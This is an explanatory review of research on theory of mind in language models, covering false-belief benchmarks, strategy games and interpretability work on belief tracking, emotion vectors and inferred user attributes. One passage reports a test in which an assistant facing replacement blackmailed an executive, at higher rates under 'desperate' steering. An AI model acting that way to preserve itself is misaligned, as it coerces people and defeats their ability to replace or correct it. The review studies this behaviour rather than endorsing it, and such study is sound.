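Suppose Priya thinks a meeting starts at three, but the organiser has moved it to two. If someone asks an AI assistant when Priya thinks the meeting starts, the right answer is three. If someone asks the assistant to make sure everyone is there on time, it should message Priya about the change, even though nobody has told it to consider what she believes. A model could answer the question correctly and still fail to send the message. Researchers call the first ability literal theory of mind and the second functional theory of mind.

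Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, used the same material to test whether models could bring about particular beliefs in characters and whether they could answer questions about those beliefs. To make Liam believe wrongly that the coffee machine is in the kitchen, for example, a model could put it there while Liam watches, send him out and then move it. In the question version of each task, the researchers gave the model a finished story in which the goal had been achieved and asked who believed what. The table shows the share of the 440 false-belief tasks that each model passed, calculated from the paper's counts.

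| Model | Answered all the questions | Brought about all the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

Three of the models could usually say what the characters believed but often failed to produce those beliefs through their actions. GPT-5 had no clear gap between the two skills. It acted successfully in 74 tasks where it had answered a question wrong, so answering questions isn't always the easier skill. Two older Claude Haiku models did badly at both.

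Forty people recruited online did the same tasks by dragging characters and objects on a screen. They scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and only GPT-5 scored higher than they did. All of them had first passed two simple tasks, which excluded people who couldn't follow the instructions. The setting, such as a hotel or a military base, should not affect the results, but GPT-5's results varied more between settings than people's did. Slater and colleagues suggest that the models may depend more than people do on associations between words. The characters in this test obey every order, which real people would not.

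Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap in *DialToM*, which used real conversations from counselling, emotional support and requests for charity donations. In the first task, a model read part of a conversation and chose the best description of what a speaker believed, wanted, intended, felt or knew, or how much they trusted the other person. In the second, it received the full list of these mental states without the conversation and chose which of four continuations fitted them.

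Most of the 14 models scored above 80 percent on the first task but below 25 percent, the score expected from guessing, on the second. GPT-5 scored 93 to 95 percent on the first and 15 to 17 percent on the second. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro, which scored at least 98 percent (rounded) on the first and averaged about 83 percent on the second.

A model that couldn't use the mental states would guess and score about 25 percent, so scores of 5 or 10 percent mean that something in the wrong answers led the models to choose them. GPT-4o had written those answers to resemble the right one closely. When Yadav and colleagues replaced them with passages from unrelated conversations, GPT-5's score on the counselling dialogues rose from 15 to 95 percent. The models could therefore use a list of mental states to rule out unrelated passages, but not to choose between similar ones. Their scores also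 rose as Yadav and colleagues restored more of the conversation. In ordinary use, a model would have that conversation, though it could then succeed by matching the topic and ignoring what the speakers think.

The comparison with humans is weak. Untrained participants scored 24 to 32 percent on the first task, barely above guessing, which suggests that they were confused or inattentive. For the second task, Yadav and colleagues relied on a professional counsellor, who answered all 20 questions correctly, and an expert co-author, who scored 80 percent. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 80 percent on those questions.

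Games test the use of beliefs more directly, because a player who misjudges an opponent loses points. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran 2,099 sessions with models and tested 251 people on two games. In the inspection game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The model or person played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that predicted what the employee would expect it to do.

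People earned an average of about 27 points a round. GPT-5 earned 26.6, which was not significantly different, while GPT-4.1 earned 18.5, DeepSeek 18.0 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 14.2. The last three improved when they were prompted to predict the employer's move first and the best reply to that prediction was then played for them. GPT-4.1's average rose to 27.8 and DeepSeek's to 25.1.

Better insight into the opponent can't explain all of this improvement. DeepSeek's predictions were no more accurate than a coin toss, and Gemini's were even less accurate, yet both models earned more. Without the extra step, DeepSeek had chosen to work in only about 1 percent of rounds, which an employer can easily exploit, so just varying its choices would have helped.

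The second game was rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned zero, one or two steps ahead. GPT-5 scored above the human average against all three. It did better against programs that reasoned further ahead, while people did worse. This shows that GPT-5 can adapt to an opponent that is adapting to it. But the size of its lead over people means little, because people had three seconds to make each choice and had to remember the earlier rounds, whereas the models' prompts listed them.

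### Disputes about the tests

Some researchers object that people fail altered stories too. *Theory of Mind in Action* (2025) reports that Strachan and colleagues found such failures, which may happen because people tend to hold on to an initial belief when the evidence changes. If so, failing one of Ullman's stories isn't enough to show that a model lacks theory of mind.

The objection is fair, but it would excuse the models' failures only if people failed on the same stories at similar rates. The students' score of 96 percent on random stories suggests that attentive people have little trouble with many of them. Human performance also depends heavily on who takes part and how hard they try, as the untrained participants in Yadav and colleagues' study show. And if someone uses a model to predict what Sam will do with a transparent bag of popcorn, a wrong prediction will mislead them even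 if many people would have made the same mistake.

A second group of objections concerns the benchmarks themselves. Some contain mistakes, so a model can lose points for a correct answer. De Haan and colleagues note that other researchers had to correct errors in one widely used set of stories and replace the names of objects and places in another, where some combinations violated common sense.

A model can also answer a test question correctly while being wrong about what the characters believe. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota et al., 2026) gives an example in which Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model correctly answers that Bob will look in the box, but when it has to list everyone's beliefs, it gets Bob's belief about Alice wrong. Bob didn't see the move, so he should think that Alice also believes the ball is in the box.

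Bawatneh and colleagues had models list the facts and beliefs in 895 short stories and compared the lists with reference lists. They used the F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of a model's items that match the reference, with recall R, the share of the reference items that the model found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 61.6 percent. All the models were better at listing what happened than at listing what a particular character believed about it. Gemma-3 27B came second at listing beliefs but last of nine models at answering ordinary questions about the same stories, so the two tests measure different things. In another task, models labelled beliefs they were given, for example as true or false. The best accuracy was 86 percent, and many errors were about which characters shared a piece of information.

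The score of 61.6 percent is hard to interpret, however. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, but scored only 72.9 percent when checked against lists written by people. GPT-5 judged whether items matched, and replacing it with a Llama model raised the scores by 14 to 19 points. There is also no human score on the full set of stories. The models' ranking changed little in these checks, so it is more reliable than the scores.

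*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports another criticism of the benchmarks, that they assume a self-consistency language models lack. If a child says that Sally will look in the basket, we expect the child's other answers about Sally to fit. In Ullman's results, GPT-3.5's answers did not fit together in this way. It gave a probability of 95 percent to Sam believing that the transparent bag held chocolate. When the same story went on to say that Sam was delighted to find the bag and loved eating what was in it, the model gave popcorn a probability of 58 percent. A benchmark that asked only one of these questions would have recorded either a clear failure or a modest success.

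Newer models are more consistent, but the problem remains. De Haan and colleagues told Claude, with its reasoning turned off, about a man who puts toys in a box and labels it "shoes". Claude answered that the man believes the box contains shoes. When asked why, it reversed its answer and correctly explained that he had packed the toys himself. Claude could evidently work out the right answer but didn't do so reliably, and de Haan and colleagues think reasoning models have improved mainly by finding such answers more often.

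One reply to the critics is that memorised stories can't explain every success, since models also pass many tests that use newly written or randomly generated stories. Trott and colleagues (2026) studied 41 open-weight models and found that larger ones were more sensitive to what a story implied about a character's knowledge. These results make it likely that models have learned something general, though it may not be specific to minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found that the model they studied most closely relies partly on a general way of tracking when a representation differs from reality.

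## Representations of beliefs and emotions inside the model

In the Sally-Anne false-belief test, a model can reach the correct answer by working out what Sally believes or by taking a shortcut. Researchers with access to the model's weights can investigate which it did by examining the activations it computes between reading the story and answering, and by altering them to see how the answer changes.

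A language model processes text in layers, usually several dozen. It represents each token as a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and each layer adds to that vector before passing it on. Layers also contain attention heads, components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The vector for "basket" can therefore hold information about who put something in the basket, as well as the meaning of the word.

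### What it takes to represent something

To show that a pattern in these vectors represents Sally's belief, a researcher first has to show that the pattern differs according to what Sally believes, so that her belief can be read from it. The same pattern also has to appear in stories with other characters, plots and wording, so that it isn't an accident of the stories in which the researcher found it. Finally, the researcher has to show that the model uses the information, by changing the pattern and checking that the model's behaviour changes. For example, replacing the pattern for "basket" with the pattern for "box" should make the model answer that Sally will look in the box.

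Many researchers use the word "representation" more loosely. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sorts the word's meanings into three levels. In the loosest, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A narrower meaning requires information that would help the system reach its goals, in a form the system could use. The narrowest requires that the system actually uses it. Looser meanings are convenient for some research, but only information that a model uses can explain its behaviour.

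Harding (2023) also requires that the pattern could in principle be wrong, for example by indicating "box" when Sally believes "basket". *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's criteria but leaves this one out, and Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, consider it redundant for deciding when a model itself has beliefs. Experiments that test whether the model uses the pattern mostly cover this condition anyway, because the researcher inserts a wrong value and checks whether the model acts on it.

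### Probes, patching and steering

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from activations. Suppose Sally believes "basket" in half of 1,000 stories and "box" in the other half. The researcher records the vector x at the last token of each story and trains a probe of the form

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ·x + b))

Here θ is a list of weights (one for each number in x), b is a constant, and p is the probability that Sally believes "basket". The researcher fits θ and b on some of the stories and measures the probe's accuracy on the rest. High accuracy shows that the information can be read from x. Trying the same probe on a different kind of text tests whether it generalises. Neither result shows that the model uses the information.

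Researchers keep probes simple because, with a powerful probe, it is hard to tell whether the answer was already in the activations or the probe computed it. Baker and colleagues point out that a complicated enough decoder could identify objects from the raw output of the retina, although the brain needs many more steps to do so.

This problem affects *CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026), which used a second copy of a language model as the decoder. The researchers gave the decoder activations from a model that had read a negotiation, and asked it what each side believed, wanted and intended. Accuracy was generally highest with activations from the earliest layers, so they concluded that models encode mental states there. But those layers hold little beyond the words themselves, so the decoder may have read the dialogue from the activations and inferred the answers itself.

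Patching tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. The researcher runs the model on two texts and copies some activations from one run into the other. If the answer changes as predicted, the copied activations carry information that the model uses. Copying activations from one layer, token or attention head at a time shows where that information is.

Steering also tests use, by adding a direction to the activations instead of replacing them:

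new activations = old activations + α × v

The direction v is often the difference between a model's average activations on two kinds of text, such as stories with false beliefs and stories with true ones, and α sets the strength. An experiment can also test generalisation by checking whether a direction taken from one kind of text has the predicted effect on another. A large push in any direction can disrupt a model, so a careful experiment compares the effect with that of a random direction of the same size.

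### How a model looks up a belief

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) applied these methods to beliefs early on. According to *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025), they could use simple probes to identify what different characters believed, and altering the activations substantially changed how well the models answered theory-of-mind questions.

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar finding in models that process video. The videos show two characters moving between three rooms, where a closed door blocks the view. Probes on single attention heads could separate what a character was in a position to believe from what someone who saw everything would believe. Many heads from the middle layers onwards carried this information, while those in the first layers did not. Shifting the outputs of the most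 informative heads improved the models' answers.

These studies show that models have usable information about beliefs, but they don't show how models get from a story to an answer. Prakash and colleagues worked out many of the steps, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither can see what the other is doing. The researchers ask the model what one character believes a container holds, and tell it to answer "unknown" if that character has no way of knowing.

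The model begins by giving each item an ordering ID, a pattern that marks it as the first or second of its kind. Bob is the first character, the bottle is the first container and beer is the first drink. Carla, the cup and coffee are second. These IDs depend on the order of the items, not the words used for them, so Bob's would be the same if he were called David.

The model then stores related IDs in the same place. The vector for "beer" receives copies of the IDs for "first character" and "first container", alongside its own ID, "first drink". The vector for "coffee" receives the corresponding IDs for Carla and the cup.

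Suppose the question is what Bob believes the bottle contains. Copies of "first character" and "first container" reach the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Attention heads match this pair to the identical pair stored at "beer" and bring back the ID "first drink". Prakash and colleagues call this step the binding lookback. The model still has only an ID, so a second search, the answer lookback, finds the word marked "first drink" and retrieves "beer". If the question is about Bob and the cup, the pair is "first character" and "second container", which matches neither drink, and the correct answer is "unknown".

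Looking up an ID and then using it to look up a word is useful because a model processes a story before it reaches the question. Storing labels next to each piece of information lets the model find the relevant piece later without preparing an answer to every possible question.

The best evidence for the intermediate ID comes from a patching experiment. In one example, the original prompt asks about Carla and the cup, and the answer is "coffee". In a second prompt, Carla and her cup come first in the story and the drinks are new, so the answer is "tea". Prakash and colleagues copied the activations at the last token from the second run into the first. Copying them after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", so those activations already encoded the word itself. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", the first drink in the original story.

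"Beer" is the wrong answer to both prompts. It makes sense only if the copied activations represented "first drink", because beer is the first drink in the original story. A model that had learned only which words go together would not be expected to produce it. Prakash and colleagues tested 80 pairs of prompts and found the effect consistently. Similar experiments located the other steps.

| Layers of Llama-3-70B | Tokens | Information in the activations |
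|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Characters and containers | Whether each is the first or second of its kind |
| 33–38 | Drinks | The IDs of the matching character and container, and the drink's own ID |
| 34–52 | Last token of the prompt | The ID of the drink that answers the question |
| After 56 | Last token of the prompt | The drink itself |

In other stories, a sentence says that Bob can see what Carla does. The model gives this sentence its own ID and uses that ID to retrieve information about Carla when it reaches the question. Changing the activations of either the sentence or the question alone had no effect between layers 24 and 31, but changing both together changed the model's answer about what Bob knew, as expected if the two sets of activations have to match. Prakash and colleagues think the retrieved information is Carla's ordering ID, which would let the model look up her drink as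 well as Bob's, but they can't tell from stories with only two characters.

The experiments used short stories from fixed templates, and only prompts that the model answered correctly. They also provide less evidence about false beliefs than the paper's title suggests. In the story without visibility, Bob does not know about the cup but is right about the bottle, so a model could answer every question by tracking who handled what. Prakash and colleagues found preliminary signs of the same lookbacks in an existing set of stories that does include false beliefs.

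### Separating belief from reality

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han studied texts in which a character's belief conflicts with reality. A typical text says that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red. They asked models from three open-weight families for the cup's colour, either according to Anna or in reality, and searched for the activations that determined the answer.

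Steele and colleagues found that the models store a cup's colour separately from the choice of whether to report its real colour or the colour a character called Anna believes it is. One small part of the activations holds the colour. Swapping that part changed answers about reality 87 to 95 percent as strongly as answers about Anna's belief, so it works in much the same way for both. Another part, at the end of the question, selects belief or reality. When the researchers copied this part from a text about a different object in a different colour, the model switched between the cup's real colour and the colour Anna believed it was in every case. It never gave the colour from the other text.

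Removing the selecting part from the OLMo-2 model reduced accuracy on questions about belief from 95.6 percent to zero, and on questions about reality from 100 to 2.2 percent. Removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference.

The study also shows that a probe can mislead researchers about where a model separates belief from reality. In one of the Qwen models, a probe on the colour words classified each colour as Anna's belief or the truth with perfect accuracy. But the part of the activations at those words that controlled the answer did not distinguish between the two, and the model selected between them later in the text.

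Steele and colleagues also compared beliefs that the text states outright with beliefs the model has to infer from what a character saw. In their second type of text, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. Switching which painter Carol saw changed the belief the model attributed to her in about 99 percent of cases. Adding a sentence about who saw what almost never changed a belief that the text had stated. Both kinds of belief were represented largely in the same part of the activations, though the model seems to form them in two different ways.

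### Beliefs, photographs and computer code

A model that separates Anna's belief from reality may be doing something that has little to do with minds. An old photograph can also differ from the present state of the world, though it has no beliefs. Psychologists have long compared false-belief tasks with "false photograph" tasks, and Sahin and colleagues made this comparison in the model's internal representations.

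Sahin and colleagues wrote three sets of matched prompts. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and Bob then moves the truck to Juniper Lane. The model has to predict where Alice would go to find it. In the photograph version, someone photographs the truck on Elm Avenue before it moves, and the model has to identify the truck's location in the photograph. The third version is a short program in Python. The instruction `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of a list, which keeps its old values when the original changes, whereas `b = a` gives the same list a second name, so any change to the original shows up under both names. In all three versions, the correct answer depends on whether something still reflects an earlier state. The researchers call a mismatch with the present state "divergence".

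They then patched the 1,920 attention heads of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct one at a time. To separate information about whether a belief diverges from reality from information about the answer, they paired prompts that differed in one but not the other. Suppose Alice misses the truck's move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane in one story, and watches it move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue in another. The right answer to both is Elm Avenue, but her belief is out of date only in the first. If a head carries the answer, copying its output from the second story into the first should change nothing. If it carries the information that Alice is up to date, the model should shift towards Juniper Lane, where the truck is now.

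The size of this shift was each head's score:

score = (f*[c] − f*[t]) − (f[c] − f[t])

Here t is the correct answer, Elm Avenue, and c is the answer that patching should favour, Juniper Lane. The function f gives an answer's logit, which is the raw number that the model converts into a probability. The function f* gives that answer's logit after patching. A positive score means the head moved the model towards Juniper Lane.

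Heads that responded to divergence were mostly in layers 29 to 35 of 48, and heads that retrieved the answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46. The two groups were largely separate, and the correlation between the two sets of scores across all heads was only 0.21. When both divergence and the answer changed, the sum of a head's two scores had a correlation of 0.98 with its effect. The model therefore seems to solve the task in two steps, first detecting whether the belief is out of date and then retrieving the old or the new location. Google's Gemma-2-27B gave a similar result.

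The same attention heads contributed heavily to all three tasks. Their divergence scores correlated at 0.76 between beliefs and photographs, 0.87 between beliefs and code, and 0.85 between photographs and code.

Scores can correlate even when the underlying signals differ, so Sahin and colleagues also steered the model. For 22 divergence heads, they calculated the difference in average output between out-of-date and up-to-date photographs. Adding this difference while the model answered questions about beliefs shifted its preference between the two locations by 23.2 logits more than a random direction did. A direction taken from belief stories shifted it by 20.9, and one taken from code by 15.6. These effects are large, since a shift of 2.3 logits multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by ten. Applying the same directions to the wrong heads had almost no effect.

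The transfer was weaker the other way. On questions about photographs, the direction from the belief task had 68 percent of the effect of the direction from the photograph task, and the direction from the code task had 23 percent. The tasks therefore share a signal, but the heads don't process them identically.

Sahin and colleagues also changed the divergence signal just before the layers that retrieve the answer. On false-belief stories, removing the signal made the later heads attend more to the truck's current location than to its old one. Adding it on true-belief stories had the opposite effect. The signal seems to work partly by directing the later heads' attention, much as the IDs do in a lookback.

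### Does a general mechanism count as modelling minds?

The model may represent beliefs differently from the human brain. Sahin and colleagues cite evidence that a brain region called the right temporoparietal junction responds substantially more to false beliefs than to false photographs, although some researchers dispute this. Activity there reflects what a person believes, whether or not the belief is true. The model's divergence heads do nearly the opposite, indicating whether a belief is out of date while other heads supply its content.

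Still, a mechanism can be useful for modelling minds even if it is also used for other things. A belief is a representation that can differ from the world, and detecting that difference is a large part of any false-belief task. Someone who calculates debt with the same arithmetic they use for apples can still understand debt. If the model reliably infers what Alice saw and uses it to predict where she will go, it is modelling her belief in an ordinary sense.

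It matters more whether the model accounts for other things that affect what a person believes and does. Unlike a photograph, a person's beliefs keep changing. Alice might hear that the truck has moved, guess that it has because it always moves on Fridays, or come back and see the empty space. Her desires also affect what she does, so she will act differently if she has already eaten. A model that treated her belief as a fixed record of what she last saw would pass the standard test but fail in all these cases.

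The errors on stories with transparent containers look similar. The old place is the right answer for a photograph of the containers, but probably the wrong one for a person standing in front of them. These errors came from models that Sahin and colleagues did not examine, so the connection is only a guess. Researchers could test it by patching the divergence heads in stories where a character returns and can see what has changed.

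Sahin and colleagues did not test repeated changes of belief, beliefs about other people's beliefs, or desires and intentions. They conclude that their results do not establish whether models engage in mentalising (reasoning about minds). The results do not rule it out, because other parts of the model might handle beliefs specifically. But they do show that a model can answer simple false-belief stories correctly without a mechanism specific to minds, so correct answers are weak evidence that it has one.

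### Extracting emotion vectors

A story usually specifies what a character has seen but may only imply how the character feels, so finding a representation of an emotion takes a different approach. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for emotion representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting with a list of 171 emotion words, including "happy", "calm" and "desperate".

They had the model write short stories in which a character experiences each emotion. With 12 stories on each of 100 topics, this made 1,200 stories per emotion. They then ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations over each one, starting from the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear. The vector for an emotion e was

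vₑ = (average activations for stories about e) − (average activations across all the emotions)

The subtraction removes what the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction. To remove other irrelevant variation, the team also found the main directions in which activations vary in emotionally neutral text and took these out of every vector. Most of the results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

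The vectors were arranged sensibly, with fear close to anxiety and joy pointing away from sadness. The main dimension along which they varied correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, and the next correlated at 0.66 with ratings of its intensity. Sofroniew and colleagues attach little importance to this, because a simple analysis of the emotion words themselves might produce a similar arrangement.

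### Ruling out surface wording

A story about a desperate person is likely to contain words such as "desperate" and "urgent", so the vectors might have detected only vocabulary. In one of several checks, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 12 messages that imply an emotion without naming it, such as one from a person whose dog died that morning and who doesn't know what to do with its things. The activations generally matched the vector for the intended emotion more closely than the other vectors.

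Other test messages differed only in a number. In one, a user feels great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. The dose was either 1,000 milligrams, which is safe, or 8,000, which is life-threatening. In early layers, the "terrified" vector's activation at the number showed no clear difference between the doses. In later layers, the vector was more active for the dangerous dose, especially just before the assistant's reply. The user is cheerful in both versions, so the vector was evidently responding to the danger rather than the tone of the message.

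Negation gave a similar result. When a user wrote that they were not feeling a particular emotion, early layers still responded to the emotion word, but by the late layers the response had dropped almost to zero. In another pair of messages, the same description of a couple's anniversary party came after an account of their marriage going either well or badly. Late layers responded differently to the description depending on which account came before it.

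These checks are good evidence that the vectors generalise beyond the stories that produced them. They also show that the choice of layer matters, because a probe on an early layer would have mostly detected vocabulary.

### Changing what a model prefers

To find out whether the model uses these representations, Sofroniew and colleagues tested their effect on its preferences. They listed 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. The model chose between every pair of activities in both orders, making 4,032 choices. The team converted these choices into Elo scores, which are higher for activities the model chose more often. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping with the fraud 583.

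The emotion vectors predicted these scores fairly well. Activities tended to score higher the more their descriptions activated the "blissful" vector (a correlation of 0.71), and lower the more they activated the "hostile" vector (−0.74).

The researchers then steered the model by adding an emotion vector to its activations while it read the descriptions of half the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, these shifts would change an activity's win rate against an unsteered activity with the same original score from 50 percent to about 77 percent with "blissful" and about 15 percent with "hostile".

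Repeating this with 35 vectors gave a correlation of 0.85 between how well a vector had predicted preferences and how much steering with it changed them. This is stronger evidence than any single steering result, because merely disrupting the model would not produce effects in the predicted order. The steering was strong, though, at half the typical size of the activations. It may also have changed how the model interpreted the description of an activity, making the activity seem more pleasant than it was. Even then, the model would be using the emotional information to choose.

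Steering changed the model's behaviour as well as its stated preferences. In one test scenario, the model plays an assistant that is about to be replaced and learns that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive 22 percent of the time. According to *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), steering towards "desperate" raised this to 72 percent, and steering towards "calm" reduced it to zero.

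The same paper reports that emotion steering also works on open-weight models with 124 million to 3 billion weights, which are tiny by current standards. As a side effect, Qwen, a Chinese-English model, began to produce Chinese words, and a Gemma model began to produce emoji. The vectors from these models probably carried other information along with the emotion, so the effects of steering don't always come from the emotion the vector is named after.

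These findings do not show that a model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour that resemble those of a person influenced by an emotion and that depend on the model's representations of emotion concepts. They state that these may work quite differently from human emotions and do not imply subjective experience. The vectors came from stories about invented characters and become active when the model processes anyone's emotion.

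### Telling the user's emotions from the assistant's

An assistant should usually reply calmly to a frightened user, so a model has to distinguish the user's fear from the calm of the reply. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion differed from the one they expected in the reply, including one from a person who had just been fired after 15 years. They compared the emotion vectors at the end of the user's message with those at the last token before the reply.

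Activations at the end of the user's message and those just before the reply had a correlation of 0.11. The "loving" vector became more active just before the reply in all eight cases, whatever the user had expressed. Activations just before the reply also predicted its emotional tone better (r = 0.87) than activations at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59). This suggests that the tone of the reply is largely determined before the model produces the first word.

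The team generated dialogues in which a human and an assistant each had a randomly chosen emotion, then extracted separate vectors for each party's emotion during each party's turns. The vectors for the speaker's emotion were very similar whether the human or the assistant was speaking. The vectors for the listener's emotion were also similar in both cases, but they were nearly unrelated to the speaker's.

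The model therefore represents the user's emotion separately from the assistant's, but it distinguishes them by who is speaking rather than by who is the user. The same pattern appeared when two characters with ordinary names replaced the human and the assistant. The vectors for the other party's emotion also seemed to contain something about how the speaker might react, so they don't represent only that party's feelings.

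The model can also link emotions to particular people. In another test, two people felt different emotions, and a later sentence mentioned both people again. At a word such as "her", early layers showed little of the emotion of the person it referred to, but later layers showed more. The model seems to retrieve a person's emotion when that person is mentioned again, much as it looks up a drink when a question mentions Bob.

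Sofroniew and colleagues also searched for a representation of a speaker's emotion that stays active throughout a conversation, even while the speaker is hiding the emotion or talking about something else. They trained a probe to identify which of 15 emotions a speaker had, using dialogues in which some speakers expressed their emotion and others didn't. On dialogues held out from training, the probe was right between 39 and 83 percent of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7 percent for guessing.

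The probe succeeded by the usual standard but failed on ordinary documents. The passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues. If the model does keep a lasting record of how someone feels, that record may be in a form that a simple probe can't detect, or it may be stored only with the earlier text, from which attention heads retrieve it when needed.

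## What a model infers about the person it is talking to

A model that represents the feelings in a user's message might also represent who the user is. A user model is what the model has inferred about that person, such as their age, income, politics or reason for asking.

Suppose Elena asks a chatbot to help her write to her landlord about late rent, and mentions her shifts at a café. A reader may be able to guess from her message that she is short of money. If so, the model's activations may or may not represent her income. Her income may also affect the model's answers, for example if she asks about a holiday and it suggests only cheap flights.

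Evidence for one of these does not establish the others. A program that only counts words might guess Elena's income correctly. A chatbot might suggest cheap flights just because the conversation has been about unpaid rent, without inferring anything about her. A chatbot that treats Elena as a teenager when she is 40 still has a user model, though an inaccurate one.

### What people's writing gives away

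*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Staab and colleagues, which found that language models came close to human performance at inferring personal attributes from social media posts. Newer studies have also found that models do this better than chance. Student essays seem to reveal less than posts do. A 2025 study found that models could judge students' English proficiency from their essays more accurately than their gender.

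Much simpler programs can also find clues about a writer. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) converted over a million Reddit comments into lists of numbers and trained basic classifiers to predict what the commenters had said about themselves elsewhere on the site. Compared with always guessing the most common group, the classifiers improved macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the groups) by an average of about 0.25 for gender and for being American, 0.24 for being under 25, and 0.20 to 0.23 for four personality traits.

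These gains are less impressive than they look. With two groups of equal size, always guessing the same group scores 0.33 and tossing a coin scores 0.50, so a gain of 0.25 over always guessing the same group means a score of only 0.58. Agarwalla and Sayer also chose the combinations of forum and trait that looked most promising in early trials. Some comments stated the trait outright, especially on forums about money, where people describe their circumstances.

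### Probes for age, gender, education and class

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) provide the best-known evidence that chatbots represent their users. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, they trained probes on the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B to identify a user's age group, gender, education level and socioeconomic status.

The researchers couldn't find real conversations labelled with these attributes, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat generate 13,900 conversations with invented users. To get a male user, for example, they asked for a conversation that reflected his gender. They dropped a non-binary category because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

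The team trained two sets of probes. For the "reading" probes, they added an unfinished sentence after the user's last message, such as "I think the age of this user is", and used the activations at the end of that sentence. For the "control" probes, they used the activations at the end of the user's message, just before the model responds. The reading probes were 94 to 98 percent accurate on conversations held out from training, and the control probes were 91 to 96 percent accurate.

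They then used the probes' directions to steer the model. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, once steered towards each of two contrasting groups, such as women and men. They then asked GPT-4 to match each answer to its group. It did so correctly for 93 to 100 percent of questions with the control probes and 80 to 93 percent with the reading probes. Guessing would give 50 percent. The control probes were therefore better for steering, although they were slightly worse at identifying the attributes.

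In one example, the model's first answer was that both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii were available. After the team steered it towards low socioeconomic status, its answer was that there were no direct flights. This kind of change is worrying because a user could easily mistake the new answer for a fact about flights.

The steering results show that these directions can affect answers, but not that the model places real users correctly along them, or that it places them at all without steering. Chen and colleagues relied on the probes' accuracy as evidence for those claims.

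### Floors, ceilings and headroom

In October 2026, a reanalysis showed that those accuracies are much weaker evidence than they seemed. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe score with two reference points. The floor is the best score that some simple description of the input, O, makes possible. The ceiling is the best score that the full input, I, makes possible. The headroom is the gap between them. For a numerical target T, such as a person's age in years,

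floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

headroom = ceiling − floor

Here Var(T) is how much T varies overall, Var(T | O) is how much uncertainty about T remains for someone who knows O, and E is the average over inputs. Garg then calculates how much of the headroom a probe recovers:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A share of 0 means the probe does no better than the simple description, and a share of 1 means it recovers everything the input reveals. We can learn little about the model from a probe score when there is little headroom, either because the simple description already reveals the answer (a high floor) or because even the full input barely reveals it (a low ceiling).

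For the user attributes, Garg used accuracy in these formulas and took the wording of the conversation as the simple description. A classifier received weighted counts of single words, word pairs and strings of two to four characters. It involved no language model, so its only information about people came from the labelled conversations. Garg could not estimate the ceiling and set it to 1, the highest possible value.

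For gender, the wording classifier was 92 percent accurate and the reading probe was 94 percent accurate, so the probe recovered (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25 of the headroom (0.27 before rounding). But a difference of two percentage points is only about ten of the 480 conversations on which Chen and colleagues tested this probe, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the classifier's accuracy runs from 89 to 94 percent. The control probe, at 91 percent, was less accurate than the classifier. Garg relies on comparing the accuracies directly because, with so little headroom, small errors change the recovered share a lot.

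| Attribute | Guessing the most common group | Wording alone (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% (97–99) | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% (89–94) | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 33% | 97% (96–98) | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% (95–98) | 97% | 95% |

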